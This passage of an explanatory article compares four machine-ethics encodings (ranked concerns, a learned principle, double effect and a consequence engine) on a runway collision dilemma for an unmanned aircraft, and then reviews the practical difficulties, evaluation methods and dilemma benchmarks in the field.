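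A prediction is the easiest input to change. Suppose the unmanned aircraft is rolling at 10 metres per second and is 60 metres from the crossing point, so it will arrive in 6 seconds. The manned aircraft has 40 metres to go before it is clear. At 5 metres per second it needs 8 seconds, and the two collide. At 8 metres per second it needs 5 seconds, so the engine continues because nobody would be harmed. If the engine estimates 8 metres per second but the true speed is 5, it follows its rule correctly and the collision kills both pilots.

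### Changing the facts

All four methods allow the right turn in the original case, but their results differ when the facts change. The table uses hypothetical scores for the aircraft's own damage: 4 if it leaves the runway to the right and 10 if it hits the other aircraft.

| Method | Two pilots aboard | One pilot aboard | Two pilots, but only the impact with the staff member stops the aircraft |
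|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked concerns | turn right | turn right | turn right |
| Learned principle | turn right | continue | turn right |
| Double effect | may turn right | may not turn right | may not turn right |
| Scored outcomes | turn right | turn right | turn right |

The ranked agent never changes its answer, because it labels the manned aircraft the same way whether it carries one pilot or two hundred passengers. The consequence engine also turns right when there is only one pilot, but for a less appealing reason. The harm to people is 10 either way, so the engine breaks the tie by choosing less damage to the aircraft, even though this means steering toward someone who was in no danger.

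In the last column, only double effect gives a different answer, because the ranks, degrees and severities used by the other methods don't record how the harm comes about. Many people accept switching in the loop version of the trolley problem, which has the same structure as this case, so double effect is probably stricter here than ordinary judgement.

### The methods side by side

| | Ranked concerns | Learned principle | Double effect | Simulated and scored outcomes |
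|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the encoding | builders, with advice from pilots and the Rules of the Air | ethicists' verdicts on cases | a philosophical doctrine, plus the builders' utilities and obligations | builders' severity scores, or Asimov's laws |
| Decision rule | compare the most serious violations first | prefer an action if its duty differences satisfy any clause | permit an action if it meets every condition | minimise harm to people, then to the robot |
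| What people prove or test | properties of plan selection, in every execution of the agent | agreement with ethicists on dilemmas | whether one action complies in one situation | properties of the selection rule; trials with robots |
| Typical undetected fault | a plan with a missing label | preferences that form a circle | a prohibition that nobody wrote down | a wrong prediction |
| Possible explanation | the concerns each plan violates, with their ranks | the clause that applied and the verdicts behind it | a proof, or the condition that failed | the predicted outcomes and their scores |

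An accident investigator would find the explanations useful in different ways. A list of violated concerns is short and easy to dispute. A proof contains every step, but the investigator would have to read the axioms to discover that one was missing. The consequence engine's predictions are the easiest to compare with what happened, because the investigator can measure how fast the manned aircraft was moving.

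### Whether harms add up, and who decides

Adding up severities can go wrong here, as it did with bumps and falls at the hole. If the cockpit protects the people inside and each injury scores 4, the engine continues with two people aboard, but with three people aboard it turns right and kills the staff member to prevent their injuries. The ranked agent can't choose to kill one person to spare several others injury, because it doesn't count people.

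The choice of judge matters just as much. In the published ranking, hitting a manned aircraft is worse than hitting a person on the ground. The team worked out its scenarios with a former military navigator and a private pilot, and ground staff might have ranked the two differently. With GenEth, an ethicist, who belongs to neither group, would make the judgment.

Charisi and colleagues identify three groups that need assurance about a machine's ethics: its designers, its users or owners, and regulators and insurers. They expect regulators to set overall standards, designers to add codes of their own and users to enter personal preferences within those limits. They also report that Germany's transport ministry announced plans for a basic policy that would bar driverless cars from classifying people by characteristics such as size or age. A similar policy for airports might settle whether a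 ranking may treat people in aircraft differently from people on foot.

Newer systems also leave open the question of who is entitled to act as the moral judge. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which concerns agents that learn moral reasons from feedback, lists it as an unsettled challenge. The answer also affects what counts as success. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) separate normative from descriptive ethical performance. A ranking could match what most people would do and still violate the ethical theory its builders chose, or the reverse.

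### Using the methods together

The four methods address different parts of the problem, so engineers could combine them. A simulator could predict whom each route would hit and label the routes for the planner. Ethicists' verdicts on cases could help the builders set the ranks in the policy, which the planner would then use to choose a route. Charisi and colleagues suggest dividing decisions by what is at stake, with a fixed policy for those that may kill someone and learned preferences for those about an owner's autonomy.

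The double-effect prover would probably be most useful before the aircraft flies. Engineers could run all four methods on thousands of constructed emergencies and look for disagreements. The last two columns of the runway table would be among the first cases to discuss. In an actual emergency, the system would have to choose a course even if its methods disagreed, with nobody to consult.

All four methods could agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. For example, if the airport's tracking system misses the staff member, all four will treat the ground on the right as empty.

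### Practical difficulties

Dennis and Fisher argued in 2018 that explicit ethical reasoning would be hard to build even if philosophers agreed on a theory. Programmers could not simply apply existing reasoning software to that theory, because the task has several requirements, some of which conflict.

A machine must balance several ethical features against one another and against its ordinary goal. Software that optimises several objectives could do this, but Dennis and Fisher warn that it makes the machine's decisions harder to understand and verify. Different features also need different kinds of evidence, so Cardoso and colleagues later gave each feature its own reasoner.

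A system that advises a committee may have minutes to decide, but the aircraft on the runway has 6 seconds. The simulation and proofs for the trolley switch took about two seconds, during which the aircraft would roll 20 metres. With a consequence engine that restarts every half second, it would roll 5 metres between decisions.

Dennis and Fisher also want systems to be proactive, suggesting actions as well as judging those that another component proposes. The runway dilemma offers two routes, but a human pilot might shut down the engines or radio a warning to the manned aircraft. A system using any of the four encodings would evaluate either action only if somebody had added it to the options. A proactive system might also find things out first, as in their example of a home robot that checks that a smoker knows the risks and then leaves them to smoke.

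People also need to understand the decision. Dennis and Fisher observe that we may put up with a satnav that doesn't explain a strange route, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates our privacy and can't explain why. They see both readable design documents and explanations after the event as ways to meet this need.

Last, they demand verification, since the rules can be complicated enough to hide mistakes. Even the fairly simple eldercare study they examined divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Verification can also be slow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that checking four properties of the aircraft agent for the 2016 article took four days, compared with under half a minute for each property in 2013. Nobody could repeat a check that long in flight if the aircraft's policy changed.

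Dennis and Fisher proposed the design with an arbiter and several specialised reasoners partly to separate these difficulties, but they state that it solves none of them.

### How researchers evaluate such systems

The four methods are backed by better evidence than is usual in this field. Tolmeijer et al. (2020) found in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that over half of the authors they surveyed gave no evaluation of their system or only an informal one. The rest used tests and formal proofs in about equal numbers. The survey classes GenEth as tested by experts, the double-effect work as supported by logical proof, and both the aircraft agent and the 2015 consequence engine as model-checked.

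Those categories can't be compared on a single scale. Agreement with ethicists and a proof about plan selection establish different things, so neither shows which system would behave better on the runway.

Tolmeijer et al. also report that only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the others, a person had to prepare the input in some way, just as the degrees and severities in this comparison were assigned by hand. Nearly 35% of all the systems could explain their output. These figures are a poor guide to systems that learn by trial and error, because reviews of work before 2020 tend to leave such agents out, as Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*.

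*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* reports that dilemmas are the most popular way to evaluate machine ethics implementations, and that the trolley problem is the most common dilemma. Developers use dilemmas because the field has no generally accepted test cases. The survey compares ten implementations and records user studies for only three: the Andersons' eldercare robot, Arkin's governor for Parkinson's care and HERA.

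Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, proposed turning dilemmas into proper benchmarks and built a prototype of a public collection. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Moral philosophy dilemmas**, such as the trolley problem, on which ethical theories disagree.
- **Common sense dilemmas**, which are easy for people but not for machines, such as the choice between cake and death.
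- **Machine ethics dilemmas**, which arise only for machines. A lorry that can take control from its driver could stop a terrorist from driving into a crowd, but hijackers could then stop it by standing in the road.

They consider common sense and machine ethics dilemmas the most useful for benchmarking. By this standard, removing the left turn made the runway dilemma a worse test. Almost everyone would choose the runway lights if the left turn were available, so a system that chose anything else would clearly have failed. Once that option is removed, a surprising answer might be an error or a defensible moral view.

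Bjørgen and colleagues also sketch a common format, in which each action gets a 1 or a 0 for each of eight features: harm to the user, to another person, to an animal and to property; allowing harm from outside causes; and violations of autonomy, honesty and privacy. In their example, a driverless car must either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger:

| Action | User | Person | Animal | Property | Outside harm | Autonomy | Honesty | Privacy |
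|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Although the format distinguishes those two actions, a benchmark that used it would present the two runway actions as identical. Turning right and continuing both harm a person and property, so both become (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Larger numbers could represent more deaths, but people would have to agree on the scale. The paper reports no scores for any system, and Dennis still listed benchmarking as an open question in 2023.

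Recent work on language models has produced many more benchmarks, with some of the same weaknesses. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) cites a survey of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, which found that the vast majority use ready-made scenarios that point out the morally relevant features. According to *Position* (2026), Snoswell and colleagues also found that evaluations that examine a model's justifications usually don't test whether the reasoning supports the final decision. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) tries to address this with a benchmark that scores both the reasoning steps and the final judgement.

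The four older methods have an advantage in explaining their choices, because the explanations can come from the same ranks, clauses, proofs or scores that produced them. They have no such advantage in noticing what matters, since in every encoding of the runway somebody first entered the staff member as a person to avoid. A harder test would give the system camera footage and radio traffic from the airport and check whether it detected him.
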